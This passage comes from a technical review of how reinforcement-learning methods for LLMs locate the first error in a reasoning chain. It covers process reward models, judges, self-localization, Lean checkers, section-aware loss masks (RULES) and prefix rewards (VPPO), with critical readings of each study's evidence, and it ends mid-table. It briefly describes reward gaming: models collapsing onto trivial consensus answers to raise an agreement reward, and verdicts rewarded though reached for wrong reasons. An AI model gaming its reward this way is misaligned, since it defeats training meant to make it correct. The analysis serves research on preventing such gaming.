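Hard2Verify is a more difficult successor. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Most of the responses are proofs, so a judge cannot simply compare final answers. A step that uses a lemma counts as correct only if it states and applies the lemma properly, which is the kind of fault that loss masking for misapplied lemmas targets. Several models have F1 scores for finding the first error on both tests:

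| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 16.0 |

GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, at 69.7. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.3. These were the leading models of autumn 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

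Pandit and colleagues also report the plain average of the two accuracies, so readers can calculate each accuracy from the average and the F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average equals the F1, so both accuracies must be about 52%. In a response with an error, it named the right step about half the time. For Qwen3-32B, the accuracies are 88% and 16%. The 16% is almost certainly the share of faulty responses in which it found the first error, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges mark nearly every step as correct.

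The same judge could probably do better than that figure during training. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes a judge can make on a faulty solution, which are missing the error altogether and naming the wrong step. On Hard2Verify, the judge has to consider that a solution may have no error. In training, the prompt can tell it that the final answer is wrong, which should make it less likely to miss the error, but it could still name the wrong step.

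Stronger judges can also be too harsh. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests how well models judge whole proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. An over-strict judge asked to locate an error would tend to place it too early, at a correct step that skips a detail.

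### Judges with a reference solution

A judge that can see a worked solution does not have to solve the problem unaided. Han and colleagues studied how much seeing the solution helps before they used such a judge in Cliff, their method for splitting a wrong response at its first error. They took 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses to problems from DAPO-Math, a training set for mathematical reasoning. Human experts marked the first faulty step in each incorrect response, following the same instructions as the judge. Han and colleagues then counted the sentences between the experts' choice and the judge's.

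They tested three judges, each under three conditions. The judge saw its own solution to the problem, a correct reference solution, or a deliberately wrong one. The table gives the average distance in sentences and, in brackets, the share of labels within one sentence of the human's:

| Judge | Own solution | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.00 (68%) | 3.30 (57%) | 4.70 (42%) |
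| Gemma3-27B | 4.52 (39%) | 3.77 (52%) | 5.56 (44%) |
| Unnamed state-of-the-art model | 1.23 (82%) | 1.21 (80%) | 2.05 (73%) |

The strongest judge usually located the mistake within a sentence of where the human did. The two weaker judges were often close too, although they solved only about two thirds of the problems correctly themselves. Han and colleagues conclude that finding a mistake may be substantially easier than solving the problem.

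They also state that a correct reference helps models locate the error. Their numbers support this only for Gemma3-27B. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the correct reference than with its own solution, and the strongest judge's result did not change. Each percentage is based on at most 50 responses and has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The average distance combines small errors with much larger ones. With a correct reference, 57% of Qwen3-32B's labels were within one sentence, so they contribute at most 0.57 to the average of 3.30. The other 43% must therefore have missed by more than six sentences on average, which is over 120 tokens if a sentence has 20 tokens. Han and colleagues report only the size of the distance, so it is unclear whether the misplaced labels were early or late.

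A wrong reference did the most damage to the simpler question of whether the response was right at all. Given a correct reference, the judges answered this correctly for 91% to 93% of the responses. With a wrong one, the figure fell to 60% for Qwen3-32B, 51% for Gemma3-27B and 81% for the strongest model. Half the responses were correct, so 51% is no better than tossing a coin. The weaker judges presumably compared the response with the reference and treated any difference as a mistake. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the judges' remaining errors were mostly wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances.)

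In training, Han and colleagues therefore use a judge's solution as a reference only if its final answer passes the answer check. This removes references with wrong answers, but some of the rest will still contain a wrong step. In ProcessBench, half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained one.

### Models that locate their own errors

The model in training can also judge its own responses, so no second model is needed. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its solution one thought at a time and ended each thought with a marker. If the answer was wrong, the model received its thoughts as a numbered list and had to identify the first wrong one. In a second version, the model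 wrote ordinary free text and had to quote the passage where it went wrong.

Samanta and colleagues compared the models' own labels with those of a panel of three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. With numbered thoughts, the panel's three labels matched in 51% of cases and were within one thought of each other in 74%. When the panel's labels differed, the researchers used the earliest. They counted a model's own label as a success if it fell at or before the panel's, since everything before the label is then free of errors. The models succeeded in 60% to 80% of cases with numbered thoughts and in 30% to 45% with free text.

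This measure is lenient, because a model that always labelled its first thought as faulty would succeed every time. Samanta and colleagues answer that the larger models' labels cluster around the panel's instead of at the start. The comparison with free text is also uneven. Software had to find the quoted passage in the response and failed on small misquotations, so only a third of the free-text cases had usable positions for both the model and the panel. Part of the advantage of numbered thoughts is therefore that a number is easier to copy than a sentence.

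When the models mislocated the faulty step in free text, they placed it too late. An early label leaves some correct tokens penalised, as they would be under GRPO anyway. A late label exempts the start of the error from the penalty, and a method that rewards the correct prefix would reward those tokens. Late labels therefore do more harm to methods that reward the prefix than to those that only mask it.

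Samanta and colleagues' later work on resets, which uses the labels to decide where a model should start again, reported a lower figure. They trained OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on programming problems and compared its labels with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half fell at or before Claude's. The responses had 17 thoughts on average, and if the true error were at the ninth, a random guess would fall at or before it 53% of the time. The model's rate therefore doesn't show, on its own, that it labels better than chance. In 98% of cases the model replied with only a number. This kept labelling to about 0.04% of the tokens used in training, but the lack of analysis may also explain why the labels were not better.

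Samanta and colleagues also had the model try again from the labelled point. At least one of four new attempts was right in 28.7% of cases where OLMo's label fell at or before Claude's, and in 16.3% where it fell later. This difference is evidence that Claude's labels distinguish sound beginnings from those that already contain an error. It is weaker evidence that OLMo's labels are accurate, because OLMo chose the labels in both groups.

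In all of these tests, the model is told that its answer is wrong. Without that information, it is much worse at recognising its failures. In the earlier study, a single self-check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also rejected about a third of the right ones. Training with known answers avoids this problem, but it remains for tasks that have no answer check.

### Sharp drops in a learned reward

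Labels can also come from a network that has never seen a step label. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The good examples were expert solutions and the model's own responses that reached the same answer. The bad ones were responses with a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors. The critic gives a reward r_t at each token, and the label is the token where the reward falls most sharply:

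$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \, \max(0,\; r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct responses to GSM8K problems and changed one number or operator in each. The best critic placed its largest drop within 7 tokens of the change in 86.1% of cases. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because this critic scored blocks of 15 tokens and chance alone would have given 56%. The result is more impressive for a critic that scored every token, which placed its largest drop within one token of the change in 65.8% of cases, against about 12% by chance.

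However, the errors were artificial, and a changed digit stands out more than a model's own mistake, which is usually plausible in context. The critic had also trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, so the test may overstate how well it finds real mistakes. A reward that locates errors well is not necessarily good for training. When Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the token-by-token reward, the model reached 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% when they trained the critic only on the last token. Both runs averaged the rewards over the response before the update, so neither tested a penalty confined to the error.

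### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the model writes its proof in the checker's language, the software reports where checking fails. This takes little computation and does not depend on a judge's opinion. A later method uses these reports to label Lean tactics, the commands that make up a proof.

Even a proof checker may report a step that is not the root cause of the failure. For example, a model trying to prove "A or B" may choose to prove A. The checker accepts this choice because a proof of A would establish the statement. If only B is provable, choosing A was the mistake and every attempt to continue will fail, but the checker will report an error at some later command.

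Most reasoning is written in ordinary language, and translating it into Lean can introduce new errors or remove the original one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a partly formal method in which a language model rewrites the proof as separate modules, checks each one, and maps its findings back to the original steps. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini, the method matched the baseline in the share of proofs where it found every error. It did better than the baseline on a second test, ArxivMathGradingBench. A language model still judges each module, so the method keeps the structure of a formal proof but lacks the guarantee that a formal checker provides.

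## Section-aware loss masking for misapplied lemmas

Even strong judges often misplace the first error in free text. Finding it is easier if the model writes its response in named sections that each answer one question, because a label then only has to identify the wrong section. *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to misapplied lemmas. A lemma is a proved result used in a longer proof, and it holds only under its own conditions. The paper's method, RULES, trains a model to judge whether a given lemma helps to prove or disprove a given statement. When the model judges wrongly, a loss mask can confine the penalty to one section of the response.

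### Two checks and one verdict

The model receives a lemma and a statement and writes two sections. In the precondition check, it reasons about whether the lemma's conditions hold in the setting of the statement, and ends with True or False. In the conclusion check, it reasons about whether the lemma's conclusion would help to prove or disprove the statement, and again ends with True or False. A program then combines the two labels:

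$$l_{\text{use}} = l_{\text{pre}} \wedge l_{\text{con}}$$

The lemma counts as useful only if both labels are True. The prompt fixes the section titles, so software can identify which tokens belong to which check.

In one of the paper's examples, the statement concerns a left-invariant metric on the group SU(n), a way of measuring distance that doesn't change under multiplication from the left. The lemma assumes a bi-invariant metric, which doesn't change under multiplication from either side. Bi-invariance is a stronger condition, so the lemma doesn't apply. The untrained model missed the difference and accepted the lemma, while the model trained with RULES rejected it at the precondition check.

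A response earns +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if the software cannot parse its two sections. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages within groups of eight responses, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} m_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, including those the mask m removes. The masking takes almost no computation. The label depends on the lemma and the statement rather than on a particular response, so it stays valid as the model changes, unlike a judge's label.

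The format penalty can make a faulty section more likely. Suppose seven responses in a group reach the wrong verdict and the eighth is malformed. The mean reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each wrong response has an advantage of +0.38. If the mask keeps only the faulty section of such a response, the update applies this positive advantage to that section. This should become rare once the model has learned the format.

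### Which section the mask keeps

Xu and colleagues write out only one masking rule. If the precondition check is right but the verdict is wrong, the conclusion check must be wrong, so the mask keeps the conclusion section and removes everything else. Their overview of the method suggests a broader principle, in which a known label for either check shows which section to penalise. The four combinations are:

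| Precondition check | Conclusion check | Verdict | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Not stated, presumably none |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong if the preconditions hold, otherwise right | If the verdict is wrong, keep only the conclusion section |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong if the conclusion would help, otherwise right | Not stated, but the overview implies keeping only the precondition section |
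| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the two true labels are the same, otherwise right | Not stated |

The verdict can be right even when a check is wrong, because a single False is enough to reject the lemma. For instance, if a lemma's only defect is a failed precondition, a model might wrongly accept the preconditions and then wrongly decide that the conclusion doesn't help. It still correctly rejects the lemma, so the response earns +1. Without a mask for this case, training rewards both mistakes.

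### An example with a discontinuous function

Suppose the lemma is the intermediate value theorem. It says that a function that is continuous on an interval, negative at the left end and positive at the right end has a zero somewhere between. The statement is that the following function has a zero between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x - 1 & \text{if } x < 0 \\ x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

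The values at the ends are −2 and 2, but the function jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0 and is never zero, so the precondition label should be False. The conclusion label should be True because the statement is that a zero exists.

Suppose the model's response has 200 tokens. It spends 120 on the precondition check, where it states the theorem correctly, computes both end values and then declares f continuous because each piece is. It spends the other 80 on a sound conclusion check. Both labels are True, so the verdict is "useful", which is wrong. If four of the eight responses in the group are right, the mean reward is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and this response has an advantage of −1. Leaving out the average over the group, the weights on its tokens are:

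| Mask | Each precondition token | Each conclusion token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.005 | −0.005 | −1.0 |
| Keeps the precondition section | −0.005 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Keeps the conclusion section | 0 | −0.005 | −0.4 |

The second row applies here. The third row, the rule that Xu and colleagues write out, would apply if the function were continuous and the model's output had marked the preconditions as met but a zero as unhelpful.

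The mask removes the penalty from the 80 correct tokens in the conclusion check, but some correct tokens are still penalised. If the false claim about continuity takes up only the last 20 tokens of the precondition section, the 100 correct tokens before it are penalised too. Using a judge that locates the first error could remove the penalty from those tokens as well.

The mask can also leave a net update on an argument that right and wrong responses share. Suppose all eight conclusion sections make nearly the same argument. Without a mask, the four right responses add 0.4 each to that argument and the four wrong ones subtract 0.4 each, so the updates roughly cancel. With the mask, only the additions remain, for a total of +1.6. That is harmless in this example because the argument is correct. But if all eight conclusion checks were wrong in the same way, the four responses that rejected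 the lemma at the precondition check would still be right overall, and the update would reinforce the bad argument.

### Perturbed statements

Xu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 examples from four sources. Two contain mathematics in ordinary language, one contains formal proofs for the proof checker Isabelle, and one contains lemmas for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each example has a statement, a lemma and a label for whether the lemma is useful. Both checks must come out True for a useful lemma, but when the lemma isn't useful, the label doesn't show which check should fail.

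To get labels for the precondition check, Xu and colleagues altered existing theorems. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a theorem and its proof and asked for the smallest edit to the theorem that would break a condition of a lemma in the proof. The lemma still looks relevant, since it comes from the proof of a nearly identical theorem, but it no longer applies. In the prompt, they ruled out superficial edits, such as a new setting in which the lemma still covers part of the problem. They then had o3 and the open model gpt-oss-120B check the results, and kept the 84.8% on which the two agreed. They inspected 100 of these themselves and 90 passed, so perhaps a tenth of the labels are wrong.

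They labelled only the preconditions because anyone can check a precondition from the lemma and the statement alone. Whether a conclusion helps depends on the intended proof. A lemma that is useless in a direct proof may help someone build a counterexample, so labels for the conclusion check would be costly and unreliable.

This choice doesn't fit the one masking rule the paper writes out, which covers a correct precondition check followed by a wrong verdict. Xu and colleagues say that only the perturbed examples have a precondition label for masking. That label is always False. A model that checks the precondition correctly therefore answers False, which makes its verdict False and hence correct, so the case the rule covers can't occur.

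Yet the mask did affect some responses, because Xu and colleagues chose their final models at points in training where the share of masked responses in a batch was close to zero. They may have used the unstated rule, which keeps the precondition section when the precondition check is wrong, as in the continuity example, or they may have inferred precondition labels from the ordinary examples in which the lemma is useful. The first seems more likely because it matches both the overview and the aim of teaching the model to check conditions first.

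### Results for the four models

Xu and colleagues compared each untrained model with a version trained using ordinary GRPO with a single useful-or-not verdict and a version trained using RULES. Every score uses the majority answer among seven responses. In the table below, the in-domain columns give the average accuracy on held-out examples from the four training sources. The perturbed columns give the accuracy on 839 altered theorems from DeepTheorem, which supplied no training examples.

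| Model | In-domain, untrained | In-domain, GRPO | In-domain, RULES | Perturbed, untrained | Perturbed, GRPO | Perturbed, RULES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-1.5B | 49.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.8 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 80.9 | 90.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 23 points on the perturbed test is for DeepMath-1.5B, relative to the untrained model. The four models' gains over GRPO are 11.4, 13.7, 6.6 and 10.0 points. The 10.0-point gain is for Llama, where GRPO lowered the score by 8.3 points and RULES ended only 1.7 points above the untrained model. The in-domain gains over GRPO are large for DeepMath and Qwen but small for Llama and OLMo. OLMo did slightly worse with RULES than with GRPO on three of the four sources.

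The right verdict on every perturbed example is "not useful", so a model that rejected every lemma would score 100%. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects lemmas. In-domain scores didn't fall with RULES, so it doesn't simply teach a model to reject everything. But o3 edited the theorems for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise o3's kind of edit as well as to check conditions in general.

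Xu and colleagues also tested whether the training helped the models to solve whole problems. The table gives the change in score from GRPO to RULES, in points:

| Benchmark | DeepMath | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam-Axiom (competition problems) | +1.6 | −1.1 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| CounterMATH (counterexamples) | −17.1 | +0.1 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| IneqMath (inequalities) | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
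| MATH-Perturb, hard | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.9 | +0.7 |
| TheoremQA, mathematics | +1.6 | −3.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Of the 24 results, 13 improved, 10 got worse and one stayed the same. The most consistent gains are on MATH-Perturb, whose problems are altered versions of familiar ones. On IneqMath, all four models scored between 2 and 6 points lower with RULES than their untrained versions, although inequality problems should also benefit, since it is easy to apply a standard inequality where its conditions fail.

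Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to greater rigour. In their view, an ordinary model sometimes reaches the right answer by applying a theorem that doesn't hold, and a stricter model loses those lucky successes. They didn't check the lost answers for this. A simpler explanation is that judging lemmas is a different task from solving problems, and practice at one carries over only weakly to the other.

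### Did the mask cause the gains?

Xu and colleagues credit the gains on the perturbed test partly to the mask. Their evidence comes from variants of the method, all trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Version | In-domain average | Perturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.8 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, one verdict | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| Both labels given together at the end | 87.4 | 73.1 |
| RULES without perturbed data | 89.4 | 19.1 |
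| RULES with filtered perturbed data | 87.1 | 74.3 |
| RULES | 87.0 | 87.8 |

The perturbed data makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the score on the perturbed test falls from 87.8 to 19.1, well below the untrained model's score. Training on ordinary examples alone apparently teaches the model to accept any lemma that looks relevant.

The case for the mask rests on comparing RULES with a version in which the model writes one continuous analysis and reports both labels at the end. That version scores 14.7 points lower, and Xu and colleagues describe its training data as equivalent. But it has no boundary between the sections, so it lacks both the mask and the two-stage format. The whole gain could come from having the model finish one check before it starts the other.

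This version is also a weak baseline, because GRPO with a single verdict scored 8.1 points higher on the perturbed test. RULES gained only 6.6 points over GRPO, and this smaller gain still combines the effects of the format and the mask. Xu and colleagues do not report a run that isolates the mask by setting every m to 1 while keeping the two-section prompt, the perturbed data and the rewards.

The result with filtered data is another reason for caution. Removing doubtful perturbed examples lowered the score by 13.5 points, nearly as much as removing the format and the mask. The standard error from testing on 839 examples is only 1 to 1.5 points, too small to explain the drop. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the paper reports no repeated runs. The score may also depend mainly on how many examples of rejection the model was trained on. It was 19.1 with no perturbed examples,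 74.3 with the filtered set and 87.8 with the full set.

Two smaller differences also complicate the comparisons. Xu and colleagues selected the RULES models by their share of masked responses, a criterion that can't apply to GRPO. They write in the main text that the untrained models used the two-section format, but the prompt in the appendix is for a single verdict. Part of the gain over the untrained models may therefore come from the prompt.

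The experiments show that the full method makes models better at judging lemmas. They don't show how much the mask contributes, and they never apply it to a lemma that a model misuses in its own solution.

### Masks that separate reasoning from answers

Other studies have tested masks more directly, although for other purposes. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without known answers. The reward for a response depends on how many other responses in the group give the same answer, so a model can raise its reward by making a common answer more likely whatever the problem is. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues masked the tokens of the final answer out of the loss. The answers still determine the reward, but the loss covers only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer.

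They also removed the mask and left everything else in place, a kind of test missing for RULES. Average scores over nine benchmarks fell from 35.2 to 34.2 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 31.2 to 30.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 43.3 to 42.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect on stability was much larger. Without the mask, longer training eventually collapsed, and the responses agreed on trivial answers while accuracy was close to zero. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their normal weight worked nearly as well as masking them completely. At half weight, performance slowly declined, and at three quarters it soon collapsed.

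So masking a handful of tokens can determine whether training succeeds. But the tokens masked here were the most open to exploitation, whereas RULES masks tokens that were not responsible for the error. The benefit also depends on rewarding agreement instead of correctness. When the correct answers are known, reinforcing the tokens of a right answer is much less risky.

Tian and Lin (2026), in *SCA*, used masks to shorten a model's reasoning without shortening the answer that the user reads. Each response gets one advantage for the length of its reasoning and another for the length of its answer, and masks apply each advantage only to its own section. On GSM8K, the results were:

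| Version | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.8 | 1,467 | 130 |
| Full method | 93.8 | 617 | 133 |
| Without separate advantages | 93.3 | 1,447 | 132 |

Without the separation, almost all of the shortening disappeared. This is strong evidence that where a reward is applied matters, at least for length rewards. Length is easy to measure in each section, but training on a section's soundness requires a label.

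*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses the same arrangement for models that state how confident they are. It gives the reasoning tokens an advantage based on correctness and the confidence tokens an advantage based on how well the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. A model that reports low confidence in a wrong answer can then avoid a penalty for the report.

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) only partly separates the reward for reasoning from the reward for the answer. Its process reward measures how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of the right answer, and applies only to the reasoning tokens. Its outcome reward applies to the whole response, so a wrong answer still penalises sound reasoning. The method scored 73.0% on one set of English multiple-choice questions, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. The main ablation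 removes an additional supervised loss but keeps the masks, so it doesn't show whether the masks contributed.

### Masks for the steps of an agent

Coding agents work in steps, each consisting of some reasoning and a command, so a mask can cover whole steps. In *SWE-MeM*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software within a 32,768-token context limit. Before it runs out of space, an agent must call a tool that replaces part of its history with a summary. The masks remove steps according to fixed rules, so the masking needs no judge, although Gao and colleagues used LLM judges to prepare data for the initial supervised training.

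Three of the four masking rules apply to successful attempts, where they withhold undeserved rewards:

- The first removes poor summaries, such as those that cut the selected text by more than 80% or less than 20%.
- The second removes summaries that the agent made only after its remaining space had fallen below a threshold.
- The third removes invalid or repetitive tool calls.

The fourth rule covers an agent that runs out of space without ever using the summary tool. The mask applies the penalty only to the steps near the end, where space was short and the agent still didn't summarise. The earlier steps are exempt because they may have been good work on the software. The written rule in RULES doesn't cover withholding undeserved rewards, even though a lemma verdict can be right for the wrong reason.

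After supervised training, reinforcement learning with these masks raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified from 41.6% to 43.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 60.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so these gains amount to nine and seven more tasks solved. Gao and colleagues also found that their version of GRPO outperformed the ordinary one at both sizes, but it changes how the loss averages over attempts of different lengths as well as adding the masks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks either.

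### Which tokens the loss divides by

As in the four-response example, the effect of a mask also depends on which tokens the loss divides by. Xu and colleagues divide by all the tokens in the response, while Gao and colleagues divide by only the unmasked ones. A third option is to divide by the unmasked tokens of all the responses together. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives code for both versions that count only unmasked tokens. Anyone who adds a section mask to such code also changes the divisor, perhaps without noticing.

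The table applies the three options to the continuity example. Four right responses have an advantage of +1, and four wrong ones have −1. Every response has 200 tokens, and the mask keeps 120 of them in each wrong response. Token weights are relative to training without a mask, where the total reward is 0.5 and the total penalty is −0.5.

| The loss divides by | Each token in a right response | Each penalised token | Total reward | Total penalty |
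|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the response | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.500 | −0.300 |
| Unmasked tokens in the response | 1.00 | 1.67 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| Unmasked tokens in the group | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.625 | −0.375 |

Dividing the loss by the total number of tokens removes the penalty from the masked ones and changes nothing else. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) does this in supervised training so that the remaining tokens keep their usual weight. In reinforcement learning, however, rewards then outweigh penalties. Dividing by the number of unmasked tokens in each response restores the balance but moves the whole penalty onto the faulty section.

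The difference grows as the mask keeps fewer tokens. If it keeps 300 of the 30,000 tokens in an agent's failed attempt, dividing by all the tokens leaves 1% of the total penalty, while dividing by only the kept tokens gives each of them 100 times as much weight. With the first option, the agent may learn too little from the failure, while the second relies heavily on the mask having picked the right steps.

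The choice of divisor also affects how to interpret an experiment. If masked training beats GRPO when the loss is divided by the number of unmasked tokens, the benefit might come from sparing the sound part or from penalising the faulty part more heavily. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compare the two divisors.

### Why the probability of a masked token can still change

A mask removes a token from the loss but doesn't fix its probability. The same weights produce every token, so an update based on the unmasked tokens affects the masked ones too. For a single response with advantage A, step size η and divisor N, a small update changes the log-probability of token t by approximately

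$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) \approx \frac{\eta A}{N} \sum_s m_s \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

(The formula leaves out the preceding text, on which each probability depends.) Masking token t removes only the term with s = t. If A is negative and the gradients of the penalised tokens point in a similar direction to that of token t, token t also becomes less likely. In the continuity example, both checks end in True, so the penalty on the first True, which is wrong, may also lower the probability of the second, which is right and masked.

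Training can also change how often masked tokens appear by changing the text before them. Suppose a model reasons soundly 40% of the time, and gives the right answer after 95% of its sound reasoning and 5% of its unsound reasoning. It is then right 41% of the time. If training raises the share of sound reasoning to 70%, the model is right 68% of the time, even if the mask covers every answer token and the 95% and 5% rates stay the same. Ye and colleagues rely on this effect, since their method can improve answers only through the reasoning.

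*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* therefore claims too much in saying that its masks keep the correctness reward from affecting the stated confidence, because they remove only the direct effect. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *MCPDisCo* about their own masks, which separate an agent's reasoning from its tool calls. The tool calls depend on the preceding reasoning, and both depend on the same weights.

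Du and colleagues add a second step to reduce the remaining interference. They compute one gradient for the reasoning and one for the tool calls. The two conflict if their dot product is negative, in which case the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), their dot product is −1. The first becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the second becomes (0, 1), each at right angles to the other's original gradient. The update then uses their sum, (0.5, 1.5). This removes the conflict only for a very small step, and later updates can bring it back.

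Ye and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of answer tokens drifted from those of the original model during training. The gap rose sharply without the mask but stayed small with it, so in their setting the direct effect of the loss was evidently much stronger than the indirect one. The two checks in RULES may be more closely linked, because they share much of their vocabulary and the model generates the second with the first in its context.

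## Splitting a wrong response at its first error

RULES can mask one part of a response because its prompt specifies where each part begins. Ordinary solutions have no such layout, so several methods split each wrong response at its first error. They remove most of the penalty from the correct steps before the error, or even reward them, and penalise everything from the error onward. This requires only one label per wrong response, and the steps after the error don't need to be judged.

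Liu and colleagues use a PRM to locate the first error, and Han and colleagues use an LLM judge. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use the proof checker. The three methods also treat the steps before the error differently.

### VPPO's reward for the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues call their method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). They argue that nobody can say exactly what score a reasoning step should get, but that the position of the first error can be checked. They therefore use the PRM's scores only to find that position.

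To see whether correct prefixes are worth keeping, they tested a partly trained model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, all 32 attempts from scratch failed, but the model reached the right answer when it continued from the correct prefix of a failed attempt. The opposite happened on one problem. The comparison favours the prefixes, because the model had up to 1,024 tries with them (32 from each of up to 32 prefixes) and only 32 from scratch.

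In training, the model is prompted to number its steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each one. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold using the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers. At 0.8, the PRM picked the right step in 63.2% of them, an earlier step in 25.0% and a later one in 7.3%. It found no error in the other 4.5%. A threshold of 0.5 gave nearly as many exact labels but twice as many late ones, which would make VPPO reward part of the error. If no step scores below the threshold, the response gets no reward.

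The reward for token t of a response is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is right and } t \text{ is its last token} \\ \alpha & \text{if the response is wrong and } t \text{ is the last token of the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every token shares in the rewards that come at or after it. Its value v is therefore 1 in a right response, α in the rewarded prefix of a wrong one and 0 after that. The advantage is this value minus the group mean:

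$$A_{i,t} = v_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \bar v_j$$

Here v̄_j is the average value of the tokens in response j. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5.

In the four-response example, the right response has an average value of 1. Each wrong response has 60 tokens with a value of 0.5 and 40 with a value of 0, for an average of 0.3. The group mean is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. The right response therefore gets an advantage of +0.525, the correct prefixes get +0.025, and the rest of each wrong response gets −0.475. This penalty is almost double the −0.25 that GRPO gives without dividing by the standard deviation, because the prefix rewards raise the mean.

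The prefixes' tiny positive advantage depends on how many responses are right. If two of the four were right, the mean would be 0.65 and the prefixes would get an advantage of −0.15. In this example, the advantage becomes negative when more than about 29% of the responses are right. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that raises any negative advantage in the rewarded prefix to zero.

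If all four responses are wrong, the mean is 0.3, so the prefixes get +0.2 and the remainders −0.3. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group. VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation because it can be very small in these groups. If the four prefixes had 58, 60, 60 and 62 tokens, the standard deviation of the average values would be about 0.007, and dividing by it would turn +0.2 into +28.

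### Results for three models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without division | VPPO, mean only | VPPO, non-negative prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
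| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
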